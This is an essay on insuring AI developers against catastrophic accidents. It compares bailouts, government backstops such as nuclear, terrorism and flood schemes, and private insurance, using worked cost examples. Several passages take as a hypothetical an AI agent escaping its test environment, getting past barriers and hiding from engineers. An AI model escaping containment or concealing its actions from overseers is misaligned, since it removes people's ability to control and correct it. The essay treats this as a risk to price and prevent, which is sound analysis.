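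Governments can also punish companies with new rules. After the spill, the government stopped deepwater drilling for several months, which hurt BP's rivals as well. In September 2026 senators were considering making AI developers show that they take reasonable precautions and having government auditors test their products, according to Ya Libnan. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal court halt a model that posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An agent still loose on other companies' servers could easily qualify. If a court halted the model, its developer would lose the revenue from it, whatever its insurance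 covered.

### Rescue and punishment together

Trout argues that bailouts and regulatory backlash exclude each other to some extent, so anyone who expects a backlash should expect less charity hazard.

The American government rescued banks during the 2008 financial crisis and later penalised them. Congress authorised $700 billion for the financial system in October 2008. In July 2010 it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the rules on banks' capital and trading and restricted the Federal Reserve's power to rescue individual firms. Prosecutors and regulators then pursued the banks over mortgage securities. JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $13 billion in 2013 and Bank of America $16.65 billion in 2014.

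The rescue came within weeks because the government feared a wider collapse, but the punishment took years. Voters' anger at the banks did not prevent the rescue, though anger at the rescue helped bring about the new rules. Trout's claim may hold better for an AI accident, because the company asking for help would be the one that had hurt people. But if banks or hospitals couldn't operate without the company's models, the government might well rescue it before punishing it.

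Punishing a developer after a rescue can preserve some of its incentive to take care. Suppose the government pays the $7.9 billion uninsured bill, but new rules then cost the developer $3 billion in profit. The developer would stand to lose $3.1 billion, including its $100 million deductible, so it would spend about $11 million a year on care. With neither the rescue nor the rules, it would spend $58 million a year. The rules would have to cost it $7.9 billion to cancel the effect of the rescue, and managers who expect to leave before the rules arrive would give even that loss less weight.

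Some of the fines for the financial crisis also fell on the wrong companies. Much of what JPMorgan and Bank of America paid was for mortgages sold by firms they had bought, including Bear Stearns, Washington Mutual and Countrywide. The owners who had profited from those mortgages had already sold or lost their shares.

### Keeping the models running without the owners

If the economy depended on a developer's models, the government could keep them running without rescuing the developer's shareholders. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected all its depositors, and another bank soon took over most of the business, but the shareholders lost nearly everything. Similarly, in 2009 a new company, with the government as its largest owner, bought General Motors' factories and brands, and the old shareholders got nothing.

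An AI developer might be easier to transfer to a new owner than a car maker. A trained model is a set of files, and Anthropic's models already run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the new owner would also need the engineers who maintain the models, and they could leave during a long bankruptcy. If the models had caused the accident, the government might want to switch them off.

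A buyer would also worry about old claims. After the mortgage settlements, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders that the bank would not do another deal like its purchase of Bear Stearns. A company taking over a failed AI developer would probably want the protection from old claims that Character.AI is seeking for its buyers. That protection could leave victims with less, but it would not help the old owners.

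### Whether developers count on a rescue

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has spent less on preventing accidents because it expected the government to help.

Bond prices could show whether lenders expect a rescue. If they did, they would charge a developer less interest than its finances justified, and the rate would rise when officials ruled out help. OpenAI had no publicly traded bonds when Sacks ruled out help in November 2025, so this test wasn't available. Oracle, one of its main data-centre partners, did have traded debt, and in December 2025 the cost of insuring it against default reached its highest level since 2009. Investors evidently did not think that government support made Oracle safe. But this is weak evidence about accidents, because a lender might expect the government to save a data-centre project and still let victims sue. Credit ratings could also help, since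 rating agencies often state how much expected government support raises a bank's rating. A similar adjustment for Anthropic or OpenAI would show that outsiders expected a rescue.

Company filings are less likely than internal documents to show that a developer expects a government rescue, because no company gains by telling investors and voters that it counts on public money. A safety budget that subtracted likely government help from the cost of an accident would be close to proof, as would minutes showing that managers rejected a safeguard because they expected that help. Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public.

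Developers' public actions are mixed evidence of whether they expect a rescue. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that it valued relief from liability, though a company sure of a rescue would have less need for a law limiting what it owed. The biggest developers, however, reportedly want far more insurance than they can buy. They may want it partly to reassure investors and regulators, but they would have less reason to buy it if they expected the government to pay for their accidents.

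## Explicit government backstops for insured losses

A backstop is an explicit government promise, made before any accident, to pay or reinsure losses above a set level. It limits what a developer can lose, so it should make moral hazard worse. But a developer may already expect a free bailout. With a backstop, the government can charge for its help, require private insurance for losses below that level, and say in advance which losses it won't pay.

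The table shows how a rich, uninsured developer would respond in the $10 billion example.

| What the developer faces | Stake | Yearly care | Yearly chance of accident | Government's average yearly cost, before any fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain refusal of help | $10 billion | $69 million | 0.5% | zero |
| Certain rescue that pays the whole bill | zero | zero | 2% | $200 million |
| Backstop above $2 billion, flat fee | $2 billion | zero | 2% | $160 million |
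| Backstop above $5 billion, flat fee | $5 billion | $35 million | 1% | $50 million |
| Backstop above $5 billion, fee that falls fully with care | $10 billion | $69 million | 0.5% | $25 million |

With a flat fee, the $5 billion backstop makes the developer more careful only if the developer had expected the government to pay more than half the bill. A developer that had expected the government to pay 20% would cut its yearly spending on care from $58 million to $35 million. Since no public evidence shows that AI developers count on a rescue, a backstop could easily do harm.

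The government also has to refuse help below the $5 billion threshold. If the developer expects Congress to relent and pay half of the first $5 billion too, its stake is $2.5 billion and it spends nothing on care. It also spends nothing on care if it insures that first $5 billion, above a $100 million deductible, at a flat premium. The developer would start spending only if the premium reflected at least about half the value of its care.

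### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure that victims of a nuclear accident could collect and to remove a barrier to private investment, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*. It caps what the industry owes the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of money below the cap:

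1. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers offer.
2. If the damage exceeds that, all 95 large reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million each, or $15 billion in total.

A 5% surcharge can bring the total to the cap of about $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act doesn't specify a source of funds.

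A private insurer therefore bears the first loss. It inspects plants and adjusts premiums, so the price of this layer depends partly on how careful the operator is. But the average premium for a site was only about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, so even a large discount would save an operator very little.

What a reactor's owner pays under the second layer doesn't depend on how careful it is. In a $10 billion accident, the insurer would pay $500 million and owners would pay $100 million per reactor, regardless of whose reactor had the accident or how safe their own records were. If the company responsible had one reactor, it would bear 1% of the harm it did to outsiders, the same share as the AI developer with a $100 million deductible. It could also take more than four years to pay, because the Act limits the charge to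 $24.7 million per reactor per year. Operators have stronger reasons than this charge to be careful, including the value of the reactor, a regulator that can close it and inspections by their peers.

The government originally provided the second layer, up to $500 million, for a fee equal to the plant's maximum power output times a fixed multiplier. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that an operator could reduce this fee only by designing a less powerful plant. The 1975 amendments began to replace the federal layer with charges on all reactors, and by 1982 those charges were large enough to replace it for big reactors. Trout attributes the change to concern about charity hazard.

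The federal government still indemnifies two groups of nuclear operators, meaning that it promises to cover their liability. For reactors below 100 megawatts, it pays claims above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. It also covers the full liability of contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. Those contractors pay nothing towards the damage, but the department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their staff can face criminal charges for knowing violations. Such penalties can preserve some incentive to take care when the price of cover does not.

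### Terrorism

Before September 2001, commercial property and liability policies generally covered terrorism because they didn't exclude it, much as most cover for AI is silent today. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Commercial insurers must now offer terrorism cover, but customers don't have to buy it. Treasury's Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out how the government shares the losses:

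1. The Treasury secretary certifies that an attack was terrorism.
2. Insured losses across the industry must reach $200 million in a calendar year. This is the trigger.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible types of insurance.
4. Above that, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
5. Once total insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither has to pay any more.

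An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums and $1 billion in terrorism losses would pay its $200 million deductible and a fifth of the other $800 million, or $360 million in all. The government would pay the remaining $640 million.

Treasury then recovers money through a surcharge on all eligible policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. If insurers' own payments total less than $58.7 billion, the threshold for 2026, Treasury must collect 140% of the federal money that the recoupment rule covers. Above that threshold, it can choose whether to collect. In the example, it would have to raise $896 million, or about 0.3% of the industry's $327 billion in eligible premiums. An insurer that had concentrated its policies around one obvious target would charge its customers the same percentage surcharge as every other insurer.

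The insurer bears the first loss after any deductible its customer pays, but the government charges nothing in advance for the federal layer, however carefully the insurer has chosen its risks. According to Trout, *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (2011), by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky, provides evidence that the programme creates moral hazard among insurers, compared with similar schemes in other developed countries. He doesn't give the size of the effect. The finding is consistent with the difference in pricing between the American programme and Britain's scheme, Pool Re, which charges insurers premiums. But countries also differ in their likely targets and insurance markets, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in moral hazard comes from pricing.

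An AI insurer with free federal reinsurance would have less reason to inspect its customers. Suppose it covered $5 billion of a developer's losses, and the government paid 80% of everything above the first $1 billion. The insurer would pay $1.8 billion. If inspections cut the annual chance of such an accident from 2% to 1%, they would save the insurer an average of $18 million a year, compared with $50 million without the reinsurance.

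The existing US terrorism insurance programme probably wouldn't cover losses caused by an AI agent that escaped from a test. Treasury can certify an attack only if one or more individuals committed it to coerce the public or influence the government, and an accidental escape has no such purpose.

The programme expires on December 31, 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026 to extend it by seven years (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*). The Senate passed its own bill unanimously on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two chambers still had to settle differences over thresholds, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*. The House bill would raise the smallest loss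 that can be certified as terrorism from $5 million to $10 million in 2029.

### Floods

In the National Flood Insurance Program, the government insures homes directly. The household pays its deductible and the government pays the rest up to the policy limit, so no private insurer has money at risk.

Of the three schemes, the National Flood Insurance Program comes closest to charging for risk. Since 2023 it has based premiums on each property's flood risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). It also charges more after repeated claims. *Flood Risk Mitigation* (Cackley, 2026) gives the example of a South Carolina house with a $1,507 premium, whose owner would pay another $482 after a second claim and $964 after a third.

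Congress has kept many premiums below their full calculated price. It limits yearly increases to 18% for main homes and 25% for other policies, and 95% of policies may not reach their full price until 2037. These limits can also delay the reward for care. Suppose a household pays $1,000 and its full price is $3,000. Raising the house above the flood line lowers the full price to $2,000. If the premium would have risen by 18% a year without this work, the household saves nothing until the fifth increase, when it pays $2,000 instead of $2,288.

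The programme has borrowed about $38.5 billion from the Treasury since 2005. Congress cancelled $16 billion of that, and the debt stood at $22.525 billion in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). Some of the shortfall comes from properties that flood repeatedly. Cackley notes that by the end of 2021, 48% of claims by value had gone to properties with two or more losses.

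The flood programme encourages care through eligibility rules as well as price. Residents can buy its policies only if their community enforces rules on building in flood-prone areas. An AI backstop could similarly cover only developers that passed an inspection, which would encourage care even if Congress held the fee down. However, the flood programme can't refuse a property just because it is risky, and an AI backstop with the same rule would have to cover careless developers too.

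### Whether backstops bring in private cover

A backstop can increase private insurance by covering the losses that insurers fear most. Trout argues that the nuclear and terrorism schemes both did this, and so arguably reduced charity hazard. Private companies accepted more responsibility in advance in return for a predictable federal promise.

The terrorism figures partly support him. The broker Aon told Treasury that the price of terrorism cover for property had fallen by about 80% since the programme began, while the share of customers buying it had risen by roughly 130%. But Aon benefits from the programme, and because prices were unusually high just after the attacks, the programme can't account for the whole change. Congress also raised the trigger from $50 million in 2006 to $200 million in 2020, and Treasury's Federal Insurance Office saw no disruption from the changes made after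 2015. This is better evidence that insurers can take on more of the risk over time. However, Treasury concludes that the private market still can't absorb the risk alone, and reinsurance remains scarce for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks.

The law made insurance compulsory for nuclear operators, so the amount they buy is not evidence of what they would have chosen. Private insurers provided $140 million in coverage per site when Three Mile Island melted down in 1979, or roughly $600 million in today's money. They now provide $500 million. Total coverage has grown mainly through the $15 billion that operators have promised to pay for one another's accidents.

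The flood scheme competes with private insurers instead of backing them. In May 2026, it had 4.55 million policies and private companies had about 643,000. An insurance industry executive told senators in 2025 that the programme underprices its cover and that private insurers couldn't match its rates. A federal policy sold directly to AI developers at a low price could keep private insurers out in the same way.

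### Proposals for AI

Insurance officials and CSIS have called for a federal AI backstop. In a related proposal, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, asked Treasury to recommend a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses, because the terrorism scheme was not designed for them (FDD, 2026). If an AI agent wrecked a hospital's servers, such a programme might reimburse the hospital's insurer. The developer would have less to lose only if nobody then tried to recover the money from it.

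Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* contains a much more detailed plan, which would charge developers before an accident. Developers would have to join if they trained a model using more than a certain amount of effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover their liability for disasters that private insurers won't cover. Trout prefers direct cover to reinsurance because the government could then influence developers without relying on an insurer to pass the incentive on.

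To set the fee, an agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely they are. Paying experts for accurate forecasts wouldn't work, since most of the disasters will never happen and nobody would learn who was right. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. It works like this:

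1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening this year, and predicts how many of the others will say yes.
2. Suppose 30% say yes, although the experts typically predicted 20%. Yes is then surprisingly common and scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. No scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13.
3. Experts also earn points for predicting the others' answers well.

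People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will therefore expect others to underestimate how common that view is, so "yes" is that expert's best answer. Honesty is the best strategy as long as the expert expects most others to be honest too.

Developers have a reason to lie, because low estimates reduce their fees. Trout suggests much larger rewards for honesty, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The second option could tempt developers to exaggerate their rivals' risks. He would also make independent experts the large majority, fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

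Trout would spend the fees partly on safety research, through a matching formula called quadratic financing. The government would set a project's total funding by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $16 million, including $12 million from the government, but if one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but a developer could cheat by splitting its money among several fake contributors. Money spent on research also wouldn't be available to pay victims, so taxpayers would still have to cover a large accident.

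### Whether the government could set the right price

The record of the three schemes gives good reason to doubt that a government would charge AI developers according to how careful they are. Trout's survey addresses the government's lack of information, but in flood insurance the government had a reasonable estimate of each property's risk, and Congress still kept many premiums too low to cover it. AI developers have fewer votes than flood-prone households, but they have plenty of money to lobby for low premiums.

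Some pricing errors matter more than others. If experts always put the chance of the $10 billion accident one percentage point too high, the developer would pay $100 million a year too much and might do less testing or leave the business, but it would still save the right amount by being careful. If the experts noticed only half of any improvement in its safeguards, however, the fee would work like a premium that only partly reflects care, and the developer would spend half the efficient amount on care.

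Trout's fee may have this second problem. He recommends basing it on effective compute, which measures size rather than care. The nuclear fee he criticises and Friedman's proposed formula for sharing liability also measure size rather than care. Trout's paper mentions individual fees, but its sample question is about models of a given size, not a particular company. To reward care, the survey would have to ask about each developer's safeguards, and the experts would have to know enough to judge them. The method also rewards experts for giving their honest opinions, which doesn't prevent them from all making the same mistake.

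Trout still prefers a fee to Weil's punitive damages, partly because he thinks courts' estimates would be erratic. A developer might respond to erratic estimates by hiring better lawyers instead of improving its safeguards.

### When a cap becomes a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three US reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims might otherwise wait longer or collect less.

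A cap on liability doesn't reduce what a company would pay if it would go bankrupt before reaching the cap. Trout therefore proposes capping AI developers' liability well above what they could pay and requiring them to insure up to the cap. A company with $5 billion in assets would have more at stake under a $10 billion cap with compulsory insurance, provided its premium depended on how careful it was.

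This plan is harder to apply to the richest developers. The nuclear cap of $16.3 billion is only about an eighth of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June 2026, so a cap at that level would protect the company's own money. A cap above those reserves would require far more insurance than Trout thinks any company can assemble.

He also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would only reduce developers' activity, without making them more careful. But if a training run's expected harm exceeds its benefits, reducing that activity is the right response, and a cap that keeps the run affordable is a subsidy.

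A cap can still increase a developer's stake if the same law makes the developer easier to hold liable. Price-Anderson, for example, requires operators to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. If an AI developer thinks there is an even chance that a court would make it pay the full $10 billion, its stake is $5 billion. A law that made its liability certain but capped it at $6 billion would raise its stake to $6 billion and its yearly spending on care from $35 million to $44 million.

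Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why public money should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good. Charging developers a fee that covered the expected claims would partly answer this objection, but taxpayers would still bear the risk that the estimates were too low. Tran also stresses that AI accidents can cross borders. If an American backstop paid only American victims, foreign hospitals would have to claim from the developer. The developer would then still have some of its own money at stake, but the hospitals might go unpaid.

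### Losses that no government could pay

A government's promise to pay for losses afterwards would be worthless if a disaster caused human extinction or destroyed the government itself. Trout accepts that governments, like companies, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

His fee could still encourage care, because the developer pays it before any extinction event. It would then work as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to others, rather than as insurance.

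The fee would be hard to set. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $104,000 trillion, not counting future generations. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would justify a fee of $104 billion a year, and a one-in-ten-million chance would justify $10.4 billion. OpenAI, which had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, could conceivably pay the smaller fee but not the larger. Nobody can estimate such a small chance to within a factor of ten, so choosing the number would amount to deciding whether the developer could operate. A regulator could make that decision openly through a licence.

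## Whether insurers can restore the reason to take care

Private insurers have to find out how careful a customer is and charge accordingly, which was also difficult for these government schemes. Unlike the flood programme, private insurers can also turn a careless customer away.

Legal scholars were arguing about how well insurers reduce moral hazard long before anyone insured an AI company. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators, because both decide which precautions to demand and check whether people take them. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz's *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) describes insurers that failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout gives examples that support each side. American car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags, while the insurers that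 cover company directors often do little to prevent corporate wrongdoing. Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but disagree about how often.

### What an insurer can do

A risk-based premium raises m, the share of the insured loss that the developer pays through its premium. With full cover above a $100 million deductible, the developer in the worked example spends nothing on care until m reaches about a quarter.

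Inspection doesn't change the stake by itself, but it gives the insurer the information it needs to adjust the premium.

An insurer can make precautions a condition of cover, regardless of how much of a loss the developer would bear itself. For example, it can refuse to sell a policy until the developer has put tighter barriers around its tests. This works only if the developer needs the policy and can't get one from a less demanding insurer.

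An insurer can also refuse to pay a claim if the developer broke the terms. Suppose the insurer sets the premium on the developer's promise to spend the efficient $69 million a year on care. Keeping the promise costs about $70 million a year, including the average cost of the deductible. A developer that secretly spends nothing has a 2% chance of the accident. It expects to pay $2 million a year in deductibles, plus $198 million times the chance that the insurer can prove the breach. Cheating is therefore cheaper unless that chance is above about one in three.

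The threat of refusing to pay has little effect on a start-up with $1 billion in assets. Even if the insurer were certain to refuse, the start-up would lose only $20 million a year on average, so it would still cheat. Its victims could then collect no more than its assets, and a law that made insurance compulsory to protect victims might well restrict such refusals.

Insurers have a reason to use these tools, since they pay out less in claims when a customer they have already insured avoids an accident. But Trout also lists reasons they may hold back. Courts can hold an insurer liable for safety advice it gives. Where claims take years to arrive, underwriters may charge too little to win business now and leave the losses to their successors.

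### A premium that counts tests but not safeguards

An insurer that can't judge a developer's safeguards can still base premiums on the developer's size. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even this would slow the industry down, because premiums would rise with the amount of risky activity.

Suppose the developer's 2% yearly chance of an accident comes from 100 tests of powerful agents, each with a one-in-5,000 chance of causing it. The insurer charges $1.98 million per test, the average claim cost per test if the developer takes no care. Under a flat yearly premium, the developer would run any test worth more to it than the $20,000 average deductible cost. Under the per-test premium, it runs only tests worth more than $2 million, the premium plus that deductible cost. If this rules out half the tests, the yearly chance of an accident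 falls to 1%, as it would if the developer spent $35 million on care.

The developer still spends nothing on care, because better barriers don't reduce the charge. It may also drop tests that would be worth running carefully. If it spent $69 million a year on care, the 100 tests would cost society $119 million a year in care and average damage, or $1.19 million each. A test worth $1.5 million would justify that cost but not the insurer's charge.

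The result also depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the premium is based on revenue or the number of customers, it does nothing to discourage an internal test that earns no revenue, and the accident in the example begins with such a test.

Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reaches the same conclusion in a model of companies that might go bankrupt. If insurers can't observe at all how careful companies are, compulsory insurance acts like a tax that drives some companies out of business and leaves the rest no more careful than before. He cites Shavell's result that they may even become less careful, because premiums leave them with less to lose.

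### Oil wells in Texas

Texas passed a law in June 2001 requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Most small producers bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state for environmental costs that the producer left behind if it went bankrupt. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had set those dates years earlier, so *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) could compare similar companies that came under the rule at different times.

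In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Companies that left after the rule took effect abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well, fell by 69% per active rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

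This is strong evidence that requiring companies with few assets to arrange cover can reduce harm. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from greater care, because the producers that left were more likely to have poor environmental records, and most of their production moved to larger companies with better ones. The figures for violations and blowouts also compare results before and after the law passed, not before and after each company got its bond. Companies may have prepared early, but something else could have changed at the same time.

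The bonds also left the producer's own assets at risk, because the insurer paid only what a bankrupt producer couldn't. Weil prefers a similar design, in which cover starts only after the company's money has run out. Critics of AI insurance worry about a different kind of policy, in which the insurer pays nearly everything above a small deductible, so the Texas results are little evidence of how a rich developer would behave with one.

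### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence on risk-based premiums comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that charged everyone the same small fee. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance, while the other two states kept their funds.

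Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed about 236,000 tanks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. After the switch, leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to those in neighbouring states. This meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

The private premiums gave owners a reason to replace old tanks. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, the double-walled tank saved more than $5,300 in premiums at present value and cost about $2,600 to $3,000 extra. In 1997, one insurer refused to cover a typical bare steel system from 1975, and two others charged more than four times as much for it as for a new system.

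Michigan raised m in the stake formula from zero. The study shows that customers respond when an insurer charges for something it can see and they can change. Because it compares two kinds of insurance, it doesn't show whether either made owners more careful than they would have been with no insurance.

Tank insurers had an easier job than AI insurers would have. Corrosion causes most serious leaks, and a tank's age and material predict corrosion well. Owners also faced a legal penalty of $11,000 a day for hiding a suspected leak, and state inspectors checked the ground whenever someone removed a tank. AI insurers have no similarly simple predictors of risk, and an agent that nearly escaped leaves no physical evidence for inspectors to find.

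Insurance may also help where other policies fail. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that small firms that own tanks ignore safety rules and can avoid fines by going bankrupt. An insurer charges them before a tank leaks.

### Drivers who let an insurer watch

Car insurance offers a direct test of monitoring. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied more than a million customers of a large American insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could get a possible discount by plugging in a device that recorded their driving, including speeding and hard braking, for up to six months. They compared each driver's claims across periods and estimated that people who accepted the device were 30% safer while it was in the car.

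Drivers' change in behaviour under monitoring explained only 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring. An insurer that compared AI developers who accept inspection with those who refuse would probably overestimate the effect of its inspections for the same reason.

Few drivers took up the offer, and the average driver would have paid $93 to avoid being monitored. A developer has trade secrets to protect, so it might demand a much larger discount before letting an insurer watch its agents. If insurance is compulsory and every insurer requires monitoring, the developer can't avoid monitoring by switching insurers.

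Jin and Vasserman also estimated that the insurer would collect less driving data if it had to make the data public, because its rivals could use it for free. The same could happen if AI insurers shared data on incidents, as Trout wants them to. A legal duty to report incidents would avoid this problem, since insurers would no longer choose whether to collect that information.

### When insurance made companies worse

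Not every study favours insurers. *New Evidence of Moral Hazard* (Shiyi Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that pollution liability insurance worsened companies' environmental performance. Trout also cites work by Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) on Chinese pollution insurance, which suggests a weak improvement at best.

Trout reconciles these results with the tank studies by arguing that insurers neglect frequent small losses from routine pollution but work hard to prevent rare catastrophes, such as oil spills and tank leaks. The tank studies give only limited support for this claim, because tank leaks are neither rare nor very large for an insurer. The average leak in the Michigan study cost $125,000 to clean up, and thousands happen across the country every year. A leak can ruin a petrol station, but insurers see enough leaks to learn what causes them.

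The results fit at least as well with the explanation that insurance reduced harm where companies had little to lose, as in Texas, or where the insurer could see and price the main cause of accidents, as in Michigan. An AI start-up also has little to lose. The main question in the debate over AI insurance is whether insurers can see and price the main cause of accidents at any developer.

### The argument over AI

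In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to grow the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would spread good security practices as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but barely improved security, and that the same will happen with AI insurance. Trout replies that cyber insurers are improving, and that insurers would behave differently if a single AI accident could cost them billions.

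Schwarcz and Wolff point out that past claims are a poor guide to future losses because companies hide incidents and attackers change their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 caught cyber insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Trout answers that every new risk starts without a record of losses, and that AI systems are much cheaper to test than nuclear plants. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran. Trout says this was the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000.

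His example is not decisive. Counting Three Mile Island alone, US power reactors have had one meltdown in more than 4,500 reactor-years, a rate between the two estimates and somewhat closer to the government's. The insurers may also have been counting lesser accidents, and reactors became safer after 1979. Still, an insurer could make a useful guess with very little data. The ability that matters for m is telling a careful operator from a careless one, which is harder.

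The questionnaires that cyber insurers rely on can mislead them. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff add that brokers and customers press insurers to keep their checks light, and an insurer that refuses may lose the business. Trout says that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. This is an improvement, but a scan for open ports and missing updates wouldn't reveal whether a developer's engineers take warnings in their test logs seriously.

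**Safeguards.** An insurer that knows which precautions work can skip the assessment and require them. Trout notes that cyber insurers now agree on a few, including multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls matter most, and that AI experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and red-teaming. Their argument is stronger for now. Requiring the wrong safeguard would divert a developer's money and attention from a better one.

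Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude the worst AI risks or keep limits low, as they have done in cyber insurance. Trout expects the same if nobody intervenes, but he argues that insurers that have to cover a catastrophe can't wait to learn from claims, so they model its causes and watch their customers closely. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Regulators also step in when an insurer's capital runs low, which gives its managers another reason to worry about a very large claim.

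Fear of a huge loss can also make insurers withdraw cover, as many did for terrorism after the September 11 attacks. Trout accepts that insurers have been bad at pricing dangers nobody had thought of, including those attacks and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic, but he doubts that governments or markets did any better.

So the two sides disagree more about a possible future market than about the present one. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, which would gain from a larger role for insurers, although he says he finished the research before joining and the company didn't fund it. Schwarcz and Wolff have stronger evidence about what insurers do by default. Trout's case depends mainly on nuclear power, where strict federal regulation makes it hard to tell how much the insurers contributed.

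### Testing an agent before insuring it

Several start-ups now compete to help insurers price AI risk, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the company Trout works for. Trout wants underwriters to rely on red-team attacks on live systems, and to require customers to meet a safety standard before buying cover. There is little public evidence of how much a good test result lowers the premium.

Red-teaming works best for faults that happen often. If a customer-service agent invents a refund in 2% of conversations, an underwriter will see about 20 cases in 1,000 trials and can charge for them. Escapes are much rarer. In the example with 100 tests a year, efficient care lowers the chance that any one test ends in catastrophe from one in 5,000 to one in 20,000. To be 95% confident that the chance was below one in 20,000, an underwriter would need about 60,000 realistic trials with no failures.

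An underwriter could instead break the accident into steps and test each one. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment one time in 20, gets past the barriers in one of every 25 attempts, and then goes unnoticed by engineers one time in 40. Multiplying these gives a one in 20,000 chance of an accident, and a few hundred or a few thousand trials would be enough to check each step. But an agent capable of getting past the barriers may also be good at hiding. If engineers missed half of the agents that got out, the chance would be one in 1,000, twenty times as high. The estimate depends on how the steps are related, which is difficult to test without letting an agent try all of them.

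Underwriters also need to know how customers run their AI systems and whether the safeguards customers describe exist. CSIS says insurers can't see either, and considers this lack of information the most basic obstacle to covering AI. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI failed three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk and struggled with five more.

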